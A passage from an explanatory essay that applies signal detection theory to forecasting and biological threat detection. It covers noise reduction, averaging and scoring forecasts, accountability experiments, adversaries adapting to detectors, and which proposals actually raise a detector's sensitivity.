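The training was meant to remove biases, but it worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it taught people to translate vague hunches into numbers more consistently. They also conclude that superforecasters' success comes more from discipline than from unusually clever readings of the news.

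In their model, a forecaster with information γ (from 0 for none to 1 for omniscience) and noise δ can rank events only as well as a noise-free forecaster whose information is γ²/(γ + δ). Untrained people working alone had a γ of 0.32 and a δ of 1.02, which gives 0.08, so noise wasted about three quarters of their information. Superforecasters had a γ of 0.60 and a δ of 0.28, which gives 0.41, a loss of about a third.

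The comparison between superforecasters and other teams calls for caution because superforecasters earned their places rather than being randomly assigned. The noise term might also absorb some systematic error that the model leaves out, though Satopää and colleagues tested for this on simulated data. Their analysis also covers forecasts made 30 days before each question closed, on events that happened about 19% of the time.

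An agency can also reduce noise by averaging forecasts. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, the same researchers found that a simple average works almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets and Bayesian methods also extract more information and reduce bias. As in the formula for independent sources, errors that differ between people cancel and shared errors remain. For a biological threat, an agency could ask several analysts for separate probabilities before they meet, then average them. This would take little extra work and would probably help more than asking one analyst to think harder.

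### Keeping score

Organizations can also improve judgement by recording how often it is right. McClelland describes Dutch weather forecasters who spent a year learning to give probabilities and were then told they were forecasting bad weather too often. By the end of the following year, their accuracy had improved markedly. He also cites American hospitals that joined a confidential scheme for comparing infection rates. Bloodstream infections in their intensive care units fell by 31% to 43% during the 1990s. Neither case had a control group, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. The Dutch feedback also mainly corrected a bias towards forecasting bad weather.

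McClelland points out that scorekeeping would add almost no work for analysts. The analyst would state a probability, and someone else would later check the outcome and calculate d′. The scores would also let an agency test a new analytic method before adopting it everywhere. McClelland suspects that intelligence agencies have untested habits, as surgeons did when they removed innumerable tonsils before clinical trials of the operation began in 1962.

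What an organization rewards also matters. According to McClelland, the American directive on analytic standards holds analysts accountable for following good practice, not for being right. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two approaches in a ten-month experiment with 1,850 forecasters. They told one group that only accuracy would count, another that only the quality of their reasoning would, and a third that both would count equally.

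The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The group judged on accuracy scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the group judged on process 0.330. But people judged on process wrote explanations that were more useful to other forecasters, so an agency that wants its analysts to learn from each other has a reason to reward both.

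A group with no accountability did much worse, at 0.411, but that comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited the group separately and didn't train its members. Training made no significant difference to the group averages in this experiment. That is consistent with the finding that training mainly removes noise, since averaging would have removed much of it anyway.

Scoring forecasters works especially poorly for biological attacks because they are so rare. In every year without an attack, a forecaster who put the chance at 0% will score better than one who honestly said 0.3%. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some top forecasters in the tournament pushed small probabilities towards zero to improve their rank. An agency would learn more by scoring its analysts on more frequent biological events, such as whether health authorities will confirm a reported outbreak. The tournament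 included a question of this kind, on whether Ebola would reach a European Union country. Analysts who do well on such questions may still be less skilled at forecasting events as rare as an attack.

### Adversaries adapt

Unlike a tornado, an attacker may try to look harmless once a detector is in use. A detector's measured sensitivity therefore applies to the threats in the test, and its sensitivity in use can fall after deployment even if the equipment stays the same.

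Suppose a filter has a d′ of 3 in testing, with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 2.3%. Attackers then learn to imitate legitimate users well enough to bring d′ down to 2. At the same cutoff, the hit rate drops to 50%, but the false alarm rate stays at 2.3% because the legitimate users have not changed. An operator who can count only false alarms would not notice the drop. Lowering the cutoff to restore the 84% hit rate would raise the false alarm rate to 16%.

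An operator who wants to track a detector's real sensitivity has to test it repeatedly against people who are trying to get past it, and treat an old hit rate as an upper limit. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as a long record of published research, should stay more reliable than evidence that anyone can change, such as the wording of a request. Combining sources also helps, because an attacker must then imitate a harmless case in several ways at once.

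### Which proposals raise sensitivity

The next table sorts common proposals by whether they would catch more threats at the same false alarm rate.

| Proposal | Mainly changes | Reason, and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| More vigilance | c | Staff report weaker evidence. d′ rises only if they had been tired or distracted and now judge more consistently. |
| Longer keyword lists | c | The filter stops more harmful and more legitimate requests. d′ rises only if the added words are much more common in harmful ones. |
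| Lower pass marks in tests of AI models | c | More dangerous and more harmless models trigger the alarm. |
| Running the same test again | c | Real threats must pass twice, and false alarms with a lasting cause return. |
| Admitting more groups to a verified access programme | c | Fewer scientists go without, but impostors have more ways in. d′ rises only if the checks also improve. |
| New assays | d′ | They detect different DNA, so they can tell a pathogen from its relatives. c becomes stricter too if a sample must react to both old and new. |
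| Larger trials | d′ | Chance hides less of the uplift. The gain stops where laboratory tasks differ from real attacks. |
| Second sources | d′ | Errors that differ cancel. A source that makes the same mistakes adds almost nothing. |
| Checking who is asking | d′ | Identity is evidence that the text lacks. Insiders and stolen accounts limit the gain. |
| Averaging and scoring forecasts | d′ | Noise falls. Feedback also corrects bias, which acts like a change in c. |
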